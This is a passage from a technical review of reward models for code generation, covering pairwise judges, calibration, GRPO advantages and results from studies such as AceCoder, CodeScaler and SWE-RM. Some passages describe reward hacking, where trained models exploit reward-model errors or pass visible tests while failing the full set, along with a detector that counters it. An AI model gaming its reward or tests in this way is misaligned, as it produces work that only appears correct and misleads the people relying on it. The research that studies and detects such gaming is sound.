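| Compare each with one pivot, in both orders | 2(N − 1) | 30 |
| V1's tournament, at twice the number of programs | 2N | 32 |
| Compare every pair once | N(N − 1)/2 | 120 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | N(N − 1) | 240 |

Each comparison also takes more compute than scoring a single program, because the judge has to read two. Giving the judge a list of programs can replace several comparisons with one call, but each added program makes the prompt longer.

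Singh and colleagues' tournament resembles the Swiss system used in chess. It first gives every program a minimum number of comparisons. It then repeatedly sorts the programs by their results so far and pairs neighbors that haven't been compared yet, since comparing a strong program with a weak one adds little information. At three comparisons per program, the tournament chose correctly on 76.3% of 131 problems, against 72.5% with random pairs, a difference of five problems.

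The tournament also gives clear wins more weight than narrow ones. If the judge scores two programs rᵢ and rⱼ, the comparison has a weight of |rᵢ − rⱼ|/9, with a small minimum so that near-ties still count. Suppose a program wins one comparison by 9 to 3 and loses another by 6 to 7. The weights are 6/9 and 1/9, so its weighted win rate is 6/7, or 86%, compared with 50% unweighted.

### Order effects and cycles

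A judge may favor whichever program comes first in the prompt. Aggarwal and colleagues reduce this bias by judging each pair in both orders and averaging the scores. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when the correct program comes first and 60% when it comes second. If the two verdicts are independent, both are right in 48% of pairs, both are wrong in 8%, and they disagree in 44%. When the verdicts agree, they are right 86% of the time, but the pairs on which they disagree remain undecided after twice the work. Scalar models avoid this bias because they read each program alone.

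Separate comparisons can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose A is correct, B and C are incorrect, and the judge picks a correct program over an incorrect one 80% of the time. Tests give no reason to prefer B or C, so assume the judge picks each half the time. If the verdicts are independent, the three comparisons form a cycle 16% of the time. Each program then has one win, so counting wins can't identify A. Scalar scores can't form a cycle, because numbers have a consistent order.

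Venkatkrishna and colleagues' results suggest that trained judges do produce cycles. They compared every pair in each list, ranked the programs by number of wins, and found that programs "routinely tie". If every comparison has a winner and there are no cycles, each program has a different number of wins, so a tie implies a cycle. But the researchers discarded comparisons without a readable verdict, which may have caused some of the ties.

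## When must a score mean the same thing on every problem?

Best-of-N selection compares programs for the same problem, so scores for different problems need not be comparable. Other uses compare a score with a fixed number or with scores from other problems:

- A developer has a single program and wants to know whether to accept it.
- A system samples programs one at a time and stops once one is good enough.
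- A company sends programs that are probably wrong to a human reviewer.
- A system has a fixed number of samples for many problems and gives more of them to the problems where they help most.

### One threshold for two problems

Suppose a reward model gives these scores to four programs for each of two problems:

| | Correct programs | Incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 5 and 4 | 3 and 2 |
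| Problem 2 | 1 and 0 | −1 and −2 |

The model ranks the programs perfectly within each problem, but no single threshold separates the correct programs from the incorrect ones. A threshold of 3.5 rejects both correct programs for problem 2, and a threshold of −0.5 accepts both incorrect programs for problem 1. Each misclassifies two of the eight programs, and no other threshold misclassifies fewer.

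The other uses fail too. With a threshold of 1.5, a system that samples one program at a time accepts the first program for problem 1, right or wrong, and never stops sampling for problem 2. A system that sends programs scoring below the threshold to a human reviewer sends every program for problem 2 and none for problem 1. A system that uses average scores to decide how many samples each problem gets treats problem 2 as harder, although half the programs for each problem are correct.

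The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't discourage such scores, because it leaves each problem's offset free.

### Measuring calibration

A reward model is calibrated if 70% of the programs it scores at 0.7 are correct, and the same holds for every other score. A user can then use costs to set a score threshold for reviewing programs. If a review costs $10 and always catches the bug, and a missed bug costs $100, reviewing a program saves money on average when its chance of being wrong is above 10%, which means its score is below 0.9.

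Probabilities also help a system decide how many programs to sample for each problem. Suppose a language model's programs are correct 50% of the time on one problem and 10% of the time on another. If the system can sample ten programs in total and always picks a correct one when there is one, it solves the most problems on average by sampling four for the first problem and six for the second. It could estimate the two rates from the average scores of a few early programs, but only if the scores are calibrated.

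The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort programs into bins by score, often ten of them, and compare each bin's average score with its share of correct programs:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) · |share correctₘ − average scoreₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of programs in bin m and n is the total. Suppose one bin has 40 programs with an average score of 0.9, and 60% of them are correct. Another bin has 60 programs with an average score of 0.2, and 25% of them are correct. The error is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15.

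A low error doesn't guarantee a useful model. The difficulty-only model described earlier, which scores every program for an easy problem 0.9 and every program for a hard one 0.1, has an error of zero but can only choose among a problem's programs at random. Mistakes on different problems can also cancel out. If two problems have the same number of programs, with 90% correct on one and 10% on the other, a model that scores every program 0.5 has an error of zero.

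### Turning scores into probabilities

The sigmoid of a program's Bradley-Terry score is the predicted chance that it beats a program with a score of 0, not the probability that it is correct. Training doesn't determine how good a program with a score of 0 is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* therefore recommends adding a calibration layer for uses such as routing and safety checks. If a model reads one answer at a time, Liu and colleagues advise treating its scores as relative unless someone has checked their calibration.

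A common calibration layer, known as Platt scaling, has two adjustable numbers:

p = σ(a · r + b)

Developers fit a and b by minimizing cross-entropy on programs with known test results. Fitting these two numbers takes far fewer labels than training a reward model.

Fitting the formula to the eight programs above gives a ≈ 0.43 and b ≈ −0.65. The incorrect program with a score of 3 gets a 66% chance of being correct, and the correct program with a score of 1 gets 45%. Because a is positive, the formula keeps the eight programs in the same order, so a single threshold still misjudges at least two. One correction for all problems, like the constant that OpenAI added to InstructGPT's scores, can't remove offsets that vary between problems.

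Subtracting each problem's average score would solve this example, but the highest-scoring programs for a problem would then get positive scores even if every program were wrong. Fitting a separate correction for each new problem would require labeled programs for that problem, and a developer who has tests to label them has less need for a reward model.

The labeled set should also cover many problems. All programs for one problem share its offset, so 1,000 programs for ten problems provide evidence about only ten offsets.

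### Selection, accuracy and calibration in SWE-RM

A reward model can select well and still be poorly calibrated. Shum and colleagues found this while developing SWE-RM, which reads a coding agent's full attempt at a GitHub issue and estimates the probability that it succeeded. They tested their models on 32 attempts at each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

Two early versions, models A and B, improved the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points when they selected attempts, a difference of one issue. But A's pooled AUC was 0.095 higher, and its calibration error was about a third of B's. When the researchers used each model as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent improved steadily with A, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

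Shum and colleagues conclude that a reward model for reinforcement learning needs a high AUC and good calibration as well as good selection. The experiment can't show which of these mattered, because the models' training data also differed. Both learned from 20,000 attempts, but A's data had two successes for every failure and came from several agents and collections. B's had four failures for every success and came from one collection, with attempts by a model from outside the agent's family. The AUC also pools attempts at all 500 issues, so it partly measures how well a model recognizes hard issues.

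A calibrated reward does not always produce the same average update as the true labels, though the paper also argues mathematically that it does. If half of all attempts succeed and a model scores every attempt 0.5, the model is perfectly calibrated, but the agent gets the same reward whatever it does and learns nothing. Calibration errors that add the same amount to every attempt at one issue cancel out in methods that subtract the group's average reward.

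Shum and colleagues' other experiments show how easily calibration can change without much effect on selection. They varied the ratio of successes to failures in the training data while keeping its size fixed. The table shows results on attempts by two agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max:

| Successes to failures | Calibration error, Flash | Best-of-32, Flash | Calibration error, Max | Best-of-32, Max |
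|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 62.0% | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 60.8% | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 61.0% | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 61.6% | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 60.2% | 0.541 | 70.6% |

Calibration error more than quadrupled between the first row and the last, while best-of-32 success fell by less than two points. Theory predicts a similar pattern. Going from two successes per failure to one success per eight failures divides the odds of success by 16, which lowers a well-trained model's log-odds by about 2.8 for every attempt. Because the shift is the same for every attempt, their order doesn't change, and a single global correction can undo it.

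More training data also improved calibration. A model trained on 500 attempts had an error of 0.481, about seven times that of a model trained on 100,000. Selection improved little beyond 25,000 attempts.

The final SWE-RM trained on about 100,000 attempts and had calibration errors of 0.051 on Flash's attempts and 0.047 on Max's. Using it to choose among attempts raised Flash's success rate from 51.6% to 62.0% and Max's from 67.0% to 74.6%. An older reward model, the SWE-Gym verifier, had almost the same AUC on Flash's attempts (0.776 against 0.783), but the attempts it chose succeeded only 51.2% of the time. Part of the gap may come from how much text each model can read. The older model can read at most 32,000 tokens, and only 12.5% of attempts were short enough to fit in one of Shum and colleagues' tests.

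In reinforcement learning, adding SWE-RM's score to the test result led to a success rate of 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for test results alone. On SWE-bench Live, another set of issues, an agent trained with a poorly calibrated reward model solved only 12.0%, compared with 20.4% for an agent trained with SWE-RM alone. But the poorly calibrated model had learned from only 5,000 attempts, so calibration may not be the main reason for the gap.

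### Stopping at a fixed score

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed threshold in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on real sessions between developers and coding agents. Its main label was whether all the agent's code survived in the final merged version. Only about 4% of the data had survival information, so the model also learned to predict 24 features of each session, such as insufficient testing.

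The researchers then used the model on 148 SWE-bench issues that agents had solved in some but not all of eight attempts. Accepting the first attempt with a score above 0.5 raised the success rate by 17.7 points over random selection and took 1.35 attempts on average. Scoring all eight attempts and choosing the best raised it by 15.9 points.

Accurate scores may not explain the whole gain from stopping early. A version trained only on benchmark attempts did worse than random selection when choosing among eight attempts, yet it gained 12.9 points with the same stopping rule. Its AUC on the real sessions was only 0.45, so a threshold that works on a benchmark may not work in everyday use. Wang, Chen and colleagues recommend having people check the model's judgments rather than deploying it fully autonomously.

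The loss mattered too. The model's choices from eight attempts succeeded 45.6% of the time when it was trained with squared error to predict the fraction of code that survived, and 73.8% of the time when it was trained with cross-entropy on the yes-or-no label.

When an agent can run tests, a simpler stopping rule may work better. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), stopping after the agent's own tests had passed twice saved 20.8%, while asking a fresh copy of the same model whether the work was finished saved 14.0% on the same runs. Asking the agent itself was less useful, because after its tests first passed, it agreed to submit in only 6–7% of cases, even though 61–72% of the patches it kept working on already passed the hidden tests.

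### Learning from ratings and preferences

A developer who wants a reward model to rank answers well and also score them on an absolute scale can train it on both relative rankings and absolute labels. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) first compared the two kinds of signal on matched data. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt on a five-point scale and said which they preferred and how strongly. This gave 6,766 training pairs after filtering.

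The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the helpfulness ratings with squared error and on the preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss. They also tried a "scaled" loss, −m log σ(Δ), where m is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the strength of the preference. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs, and on the part of it that compares correct and incorrect math and code:

| Training | Overall | Math and code |
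|---|---|---|
| Regression on ratings | 93.0 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.9 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 | 98.1 |

The best version of each single method did about equally well overall, and training with one method and then the other did better than either alone. The last row shows the result of moving the network's weights further in the direction they moved during the second stage. On math and code, plain Bradley-Terry training beat the two-stage model until the researchers added this step.

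The two-stage model ranks answers well but loses the absolute scale. The regression model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, the range of the ratings, so a developer can discard training data below a fixed score. The final two-stage model's scores ranged from −33.50 to 2.654. The researchers say that such scores make sense only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

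These results may not carry over to code because their labels are human judgments of helpfulness. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, so the preferences added information to the ratings. Pairs built from pass-or-fail results add no information to those results, so combining the losses can change only what training emphasizes.

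A developer can also train with both losses at once, as in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. One shared network feeds two linear heads. The first learns from preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second learns ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity with squared error. The two heads can use different data. In principle, a developer could use the first head to choose a program and the second to decide whether to accept it, but the study used general preference data and didn't test this.

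A side-by-side judge can also learn both to rate answers and to choose between them. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that rates two answers for helpfulness and names the better one. Its reward gives 4 points for the right choice and subtracts points for inaccurate ratings, plus another half point if the ratings contradict the choice. In 78% of training groups, the judge chose the same answer in every sample, so a reward for the choice alone would have provided no signal. The ratings still differed, and calibration kept improving after accuracy had stopped improving.

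Developers of search and advertising systems face the same problem, since they need both to rank items and to estimate how likely a user is to click on each. *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (2025) lists several methods that combine a pointwise calibration loss with a pairwise or listwise ranking loss. One of them, JRC, separates the two goals by giving each item two scores, one for a click and one for no click.

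### Ratings with fixed ends

An ordinal reward model predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the scale runs from 1 to 9, and the probabilities come from the language model's normal output for those nine digits. The score is the average rating, weighted by these probabilities.

The model can learn from pairs alone, using the negative logarithm of the probability that the better answer gets a higher rating than the worse one as the loss. Suppose program A has a 60% chance of a rating of 8 and a 40% chance of a 5, while program B has a 50% chance of a 6 and a 50% chance of a 3. A gets the higher rating with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The average ratings are 6.8 for A and 4.5 for B.

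Because the scale has fixed ends, the model can't add the same large number to every score. But comparing pairs of answers still doesn't determine what a rating of 6 means. The researchers therefore added the labels "good", "normal" and "bad" and trained the model to rate good answers 7–9, normal ones 4–6 and bad ones 1–3.

A 32-billion-parameter model had a calibration error on RewardBench of 26.7% before training, 10.6% after training on pairs and 5.2% with the added labels. The researchers measured this error on the three quality levels, using labels that GPT-4o and people had checked. On pairs of correct and incorrect Python programs, the added labels raised accuracy by 1.0 to 7.9 points for three of four model sizes and lowered it by 0.4 points for the fourth. The researchers didn't measure calibration on code separately.

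### Centering scores at zero

Eisenstein and colleagues use a penalty that pulls the midpoint of each pair's scores towards zero, which requires no new labels. If this penalty brought the midpoints for both problems in the eight-program example to 0, a threshold of 0 would classify every program correctly.

However, problems where every program failed supply no pairs, so the penalty never applies to them. On a similar new problem, the model might still score the least bad program above 0.

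### A combined loss tested on code

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Top Pass*, combined a pairwise loss with cross-entropy to rank programs by correctness:

L = Σ (1 − Δ)² + 0.3 · cross-entropy

The sum runs over pairs of one correct and one incorrect program for the same problem. It includes only the highest-scoring programs of each kind, so training concentrates on the top of the ranking. On CodeContests, for example, the researchers kept the top 90% of the correct programs and the top 50% of the incorrect ones.

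They built the ranker from CodeBERT, a small model trained on code, and had it rank 200 programs from DeepSeek-Coder for each of 165 CodeContests problems. The table shows how often the top one, three, five or ten programs included a correct one:

| Loss | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 9.7% | 13.3% | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| Pairwise only | 7.9% | 10.9% | 13.9% | 18.8% |
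| Cross-entropy only | 7.3% | 10.3% | 13.3% | 17.0% |

The combined loss's top choice solved about 16 problems, compared with 13 for the pairwise loss and 12 for cross-entropy. This small lead also depended on the weight of the cross-entropy term. With a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the combined loss solved 7.3% of the problems, fewer than the pairwise loss alone.

The evidence against using cross-entropy alone is stronger. On the 5,000 APPS test problems, the model trained with the combined loss ranked a correct program first 20.4% of the time, compared with 19.1% for Inala and colleagues' classifier, a difference of about 65 problems. It also did better on MBPP and HumanEval, by less than two points on each. When Lyu and colleagues removed tests so that more incorrect programs passed, the combined model's performance barely changed, while the classifier's fell sharply.

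All of these results measure selection. Lyu and colleagues didn't report calibration or try a fixed threshold, so the experiment doesn't show whether the cross-entropy term made scores comparable across problems.

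## How do these reward models perform in reinforcement learning?

GRPO compares each program only with other programs for the same problem, so it can use a reward model whose scores aren't comparable across problems. The results are mixed. Training with AceCoder's reward model worked less well than using test results as the reward for two of three starting models, while training with CodeScaler worked better than using test results in all six of its comparisons.

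### Why a problem's offset cancels

For a group of programs with rewards R₁ to R_G, GRPO gives program i the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The update makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the reward model adds the same number b to every score for one problem, the group's mean also rises by b, so the numerator stays the same: (Rᵢ + b) − (mean + b) = Rᵢ − mean. The standard deviation doesn't change either, because it measures only spread.

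In the previous section's example, no single threshold worked for both problems because one had scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2 and the other had 1, 0, −1 and −2. GRPO turns both sets into the same advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

The offset also cancels in RLOO and in Dr. GRPO, which is GRPO without the division. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that the two methods differ only by a constant factor of G/(G − 1).

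*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives that, with pass-or-fail rewards and a large group, dividing by the group's standard deviation weights a small improvement on a problem with success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). The weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%, so improvements on very easy and very hard problems count for more.

With a learned reward, the division can also amplify noise. Suppose four programs are all equally wrong and score 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.03. Their advantages are again +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, even though the score differences are meaningless. With a pass-or-fail reward, all four would score the same, so the group would be left out of the update. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) concludes that the division helps when rewards are reliable but hurts when they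 are noisy and close together. In its experiments with a Bradley-Terry-style reward on general writing tasks, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the answers.

### When CodeScaler's absolute level matters

A Bradley-Terry score can be negative, so if broken code got a reward of 0, it could rank above a working program that scored −2. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by passing each score z through ln(1 + e^z), which is always positive. Code that doesn't parse, or that the language model splits across several blocks, gets 0.

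The offset no longer cancels in a group that contains invalid code. On programs from a training run, CodeScaler's average score was 10.94 for correct programs and 3.77 for incorrect ones. Take a group with one correct program, two incorrect ones and one syntax error, and shift the reward model's scores by 10 in either direction:

| Program | Score | Advantage | Advantage, scores 10 lower | Advantage, scores 10 higher |
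|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10.94 | +1.59 | +1.73 | +1.16 |
| Incorrect (each of two) | 3.77 | −0.21 | −0.58 | +0.22 |
| Syntax error | none | −1.17 | −0.58 | −1.60 |

Incorrect programs with the lower scores are treated no better than the program with the syntax error, much as under a pass-or-fail reward, while training makes them more likely if they get the higher scores. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same in all three cases, so only the starting model and how training goes determine which case occurs. The problem should shrink as the language model learns to write valid code.

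### AceCoder: a learned reward against tests

Zeng and colleagues trained three language models with two rewards each. One reward was the score from their 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the other was 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. They used the quarter of their questions on which sampled programs had low and varied pass rates, with eight programs per question. The table shows averages across their benchmarks:

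| Starting model | Before training | Learned reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |

Each combination was run only once, so the gaps of 0.6 points in the first and last rows are weak evidence. The base model's gap of 3.2 points is stronger evidence. With the learned reward, that model improved from 61.6 to 83.5 on HumanEval but got worse on benchmarks unlike the short exercises in the training data. On BigCodeBench, where programs call many libraries, its score for completing code fell from 45.8 to 41.9, while the test reward raised it to 48.6.

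A reward model that helps select programs can add little when used as the reward in reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, using a reward model to select the best of 64 programs raised the average by 2.6 points over greedy decoding, while using the same model as the reward raised it by 0.1 points.

Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which a language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Suppose one program in 1,000 has a feature that the reward model wrongly scores very highly, such as long, confident comments. Fewer than 1% of groups of eight would include such a program, so the mistake would hardly affect best-of-8 selection. But in reinforcement learning, the program would get the largest advantage whenever it appeared, and each update would make the feature more common. If its frequency doubled ten times, nearly every program would have it. A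 developer can detect reward hacking by running tests during training, because the reward keeps rising while the share of correct programs stalls or falls.

Two other explanations fit AceCoder's results. The reward model never trained on programs that fail every test, which a base model probably writes more often than an instruction-tuned one. AceCoder also used Reinforce++ instead of GRPO. Standard Reinforce++ compares each program with the whole training batch, so offsets between problems don't cancel. These offsets don't change the average direction of the updates, but they add noise when there are only eight programs per question.

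Language models can also hack rewards based on tests. In several runs in *hacktrace* (2026), the trained language model passed at least 90% of the visible tests but less than 2% of the full set. *hacktrace* addressed this with a detector that checked the language model's hidden states for signs of a shortcut and lowered the reward when it found one. With Qwen3-14B, this reduced cheating by 94.5 percentage points and raised the share of honest solutions by 36.6 points.

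### CodeScaler: a learned reward that beat tests

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on three collections of problems. DeepCoder has verified tests, and the other two are synthetic collections with automatically generated ones. The table shows average success rates over LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and CodeForces:

| Training problems | 8B, tests | 8B, CodeScaler | 14B, tests | 14B, CodeScaler |
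|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.96 | 24.96 | 31.79 | 31.79 |
| DeepCoder | 37.01 | 38.56 | 39.12 | 43.35 |
| KodCode | 33.54 | 35.26 | 37.73 | 39.44 |
| rStarCoder | 35.43 | 36.07 | 38.42 | 40.60 |

CodeScaler scored higher in every comparison, by 0.6 to 4.2 points. Its lead was largest on DeepCoder, which has the best tests. On that dataset, the 14-billion-parameter model trained with CodeScaler scored 6.2 points higher on MBPP and 5.0 points higher on CodeContests than the same model trained with tests.

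Better labels can't explain the DeepCoder result, because CodeScaler's own training labels came from the same tests. Zhu and colleagues credit its continuous scores, which can distinguish between programs that all pass or all fail. But pass rates also distinguish between failing programs, and they did not beat a binary reward in the experiments described earlier, so continuous scores can't be the whole explanation. CodeScaler's scores may also reflect something that pass rates miss, for example by ranking a sound algorithm with a small bug above a brute-force program that passes more tests, but Zhu and colleagues did not check this.

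CodeScaler also had an advantage on DeepCoder, because its training pairs came from an earlier reinforcement learning run on the same problems. The DeepCoder result therefore depends on two rounds of training, and the first round needed the tests. The gains on KodCode and rStarCoder are better evidence that the reward model works on problems outside its training data.

CodeScaler gave a correct program a higher score than an incorrect one 87.9% of the time. Zhu and colleagues measured this on programs that Qwen3-8B-Base wrote for DeepCoder problems during training. CodeScaler's training pairs also came from DeepCoder, so its accuracy on new problems could be lower. The researchers drew the two programs at random, apparently from all problems together, so recognizing hard problems and giving their programs lower scores would also raise the figure. They call the scores "well-calibrated", but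 ranking accuracy doesn't measure calibration.

### Other reward models under the same training

The two older reward models did worse than tests when used to train the 8-billion-parameter language model on DeepCoder's problems. The table compares them with three sizes of CodeScaler. The best-of-8 column shows how well each reward model chose among programs from a different language model.

| Reward | Best-of-8 selection | After reinforcement learning |
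|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 29.3 |
| AceCode-RM-7B | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| CodeScaler-1.7B | 38.2 | 35.4 |
| CodeScaler-4B | 39.8 | 37.2 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| Tests | – | 37.0 |

Skywork's model chose better programs than the two smaller CodeScalers but gave the worst results in the table when used as the reward in reinforcement learning. Shum and colleagues found a similar mismatch with two reward models for software agents. The two were equally good at selection, but training with one of them collapsed. The CodeScaler models may do better in reinforcement learning because they were trained on programs that the same language model wrote at many stages of such a run.

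Part of the difference comes from the safeguards against invalid code. Adding the syntax check and the ln(1 + e^z) rescaling to Skywork's model raised its result by 2.7 points, from 29.3 to 32.0. Replacing Skywork's model with CodeScaler and keeping the safeguards raised the result to 38.6, a further 6.6 points that come from training on code pairs. If AceCode-RM also gained 2.7 points from the safeguards, it would reach 35.9, still below the result with tests.

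Zhu and colleagues then trained on DeepCoder's 24,000 problems and another 20,000 that a language model wrote by recombining concepts from existing problems. The new problems had no tests, so there is no test-based run to compare with. Training with CodeScaler brought the average score to 39.60, which is 14.64 points above the untrained model. But DeepCoder's problems alone had already given a gain of 13.60 points, so the new ones added about one.

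The older reward models didn't work well with the larger collection. Training with Skywork's model collapsed, as the answers grew extremely long and the reward fell sharply. This looks more like instability than reward hacking, which would push the reward up. With AceCode-RM, performance declined steadily during training. Zhu and colleagues found that keeping GRPO's optional penalty for drifting from the original language model helps, especially when synthetic problems vary in quality.

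### What these comparisons leave open

AceCoder and CodeScaler each compare raw test results with a reward model trained on pairs. Neither compares that model with one trained on absolute labels, so the results can't show which loss produces a better reward. All the learned rewards in the table above came from pairwise training, yet their results range from 29.3 to 38.6, so starting models, training programs and safeguards clearly matter a lot.

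A reward model trained on absolute labels can also improve on tests alone as a reward, as Shum and colleagues found when they added SWE-RM's score to the test result. Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on the same programs, but compared how well they scored finished programs, not how well they worked as rewards.

Whether another reward outperforms running tests can also depend on the language model. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compared several simple rewards on four models. Running tests worked best for Qwen2.5-Coder, but static checking, which analyzes code without running it, did better overall for the other three.

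Absolute labels teach a reward model the correct offset for each problem, but GRPO cancels these offsets and so removes one advantage of the labels. Absolute labels could still help a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the policy can't solve a problem, a calibrated model that scores every program near 0.02 would then cause only a small update, whereas Bradley-Terry scores for the same programs might be far apart and cause a larger one.

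### Adding a ranking to test results

A developer who has tests can keep them and use a ranking only to separate programs with the same result. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, do this for math and logic problems. They sort the answers in each group with correct ones first, prefer shorter answers among the correct ones, and use a reward model to settle the remaining order. The reward is

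R = c + 0.1 · tanh(n/k − 1)

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, k is the answer's rank and n is the lowest rank. The bonus is almost 0.1 for the top answer and 0 for the last, so an incorrect answer can't overtake a correct one.

The small bonus can still have a large effect when all eight answers are wrong, because GRPO's division scales it up and gives the best wrong answer an advantage of about +1.1. The division also scales up small partial credit for passing some tests. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that earn extra reward at each step, where a bonus that is small compared with the main reward can still dominate the update.

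Niu and colleagues limit this by capping the advantage of any incorrect answer at +0.001 and keeping the advantage of any correct answer above −0.001. When every answer in a group is wrong, training then pushes the language model away from the worst ones but barely pushes it towards the best. With an 8-billion-parameter model, their method averaged 65.9% on eight math benchmarks, compared with 62.9% for ordinary GRPO. On two kinds of logic puzzle, it averaged 64.8%, compared with 54.3% for GRPO.

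They also tried replacing a reward model's scores with ranks when no correctness check was available. The reward then runs in equal steps from 1 for the best answer to 0 for the worst. On writing tasks, this raised the average from 72.9 to 73.6 with one existing reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with another.

Replacing scores with ranks limits the effect of extreme scores on training. If four answers score 3, 2.9, 2.8 and −20, GRPO gives the first three nearly equal advantages of about 0.6, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation. With ranks, their advantages are evenly spaced at +1.34, +0.45 and −0.45. This is useful if the small gaps between their scores reflect real differences in quality, but it amplifies noise if they don't. Niu and colleagues did not test on code, where a reward model's errors may differ.

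### Agents that rank their own attempts

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* applies the idea to agents that fix software, using the comparisons within passing and failing groups described earlier. Its method, behavioral self-rewarding, needs no separate reward model because the language model in training judges its own attempts, given the actions in each attempt and a reference solution. It judges which of two failed attempts made more progress towards the bug, or which of two successful ones was more efficient and better targeted.

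The method rescales each resulting Bradley-Terry score to a number q between −1 and 1. An attempt then earns a·q if it fails and 1 + b·q if it passes. Failures therefore earn at most a, and successes earn at least 1 − b. The developers require a + b to be less than 1, so every success earns more than every failure.

In the main experiments, a is 0.15 and b is 0, so the ranking affects only failed attempts. Like RLOO, the training method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which keeps the bonus small. For four failed attempts, the advantages would be:

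| Reward | Advantage in this method | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| +0.15 | +0.20 | +1.34 |
| +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.45 |
| −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| −0.15 | −0.20 | −1.34 |

For comparison, a single success in a group with three failures, each with a reward of 0, would have an advantage of 1 in this method and 1.73 in GRPO. Ranking failures therefore lets the agent learn from a group with no successes without giving that group as much weight as one with a success.

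The study compared agents trained with and without the ranking on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 300 from SWE-bench-Live:

| Model and training steps | Verified, tests only | Verified, with ranking | Live, tests only | Live, with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 270 | 31.0 | 33.2 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 | 32.1 | 34.7 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 7.7 | 8.6 |

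The gains from ranking are small but consistent. Random bonuses of the same size left Qwen3-14B at 30.9% on SWE-bench Verified, so the ranking itself seems to matter. Ranking only the successes gave 32.0%, and ranking both successes and failures gave 33.1%, no better than ranking failures alone. The comparisons added about 20% to the training time, but 270 steps with the ranking beat 400 steps without it, so longer training doesn't explain the gain.

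The reference solution may explain part of the gain, because it gives the judge information that a pass-or-fail result doesn't contain. In preliminary tests, the researchers saw no clear improvement from grading each attempt separately against a list of criteria, which produces absolute labels, or from ranking a whole group at once. They tuned neither alternative, so these tests provide little evidence that relative judgments make better rewards.

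### Training the language model on pairs directly

Preference pairs can also train the language model that writes the code, without a reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the loss for a better program y⁺ and a worse one y⁻ is

L = −log σ(β · log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β · log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)))

Here π is the probability the language model assigns to a program during training, π₀ is the probability it assigned before training, and β is a constant. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with β · log(π/π₀) as the score, so the language model acts as its own reward model. In *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024) built about 3,000 pairs, each with one program that passed its tests and one that failed. Training CodeQwen1.5-7B on pairs of its own programs raised its HumanEval score from 82.9% to 87.8%, while fine-tuning it on only the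 correct programs lowered the score to 79.3%. Training it on pairs of another model's programs raised the score to 86.0%.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DSTC*, used tests that the language model wrote itself. They ran every program against every test, then chose a program that passed many tests and rejected one that passed few. To make each label more reliable, they appended a test to each program, one that the chosen program passed or one that the rejected program failed. They tried both DPO and KTO, a method that learns from individual programs labeled good or bad. The table shows StarCoder2-15B's average over eight benchmark scores, which was 47.5 before training:

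| Training data | DPO, relative labels | KTO, absolute labels |
|---|---|---|
| Without the selection method | 47.8 | 45.2 |
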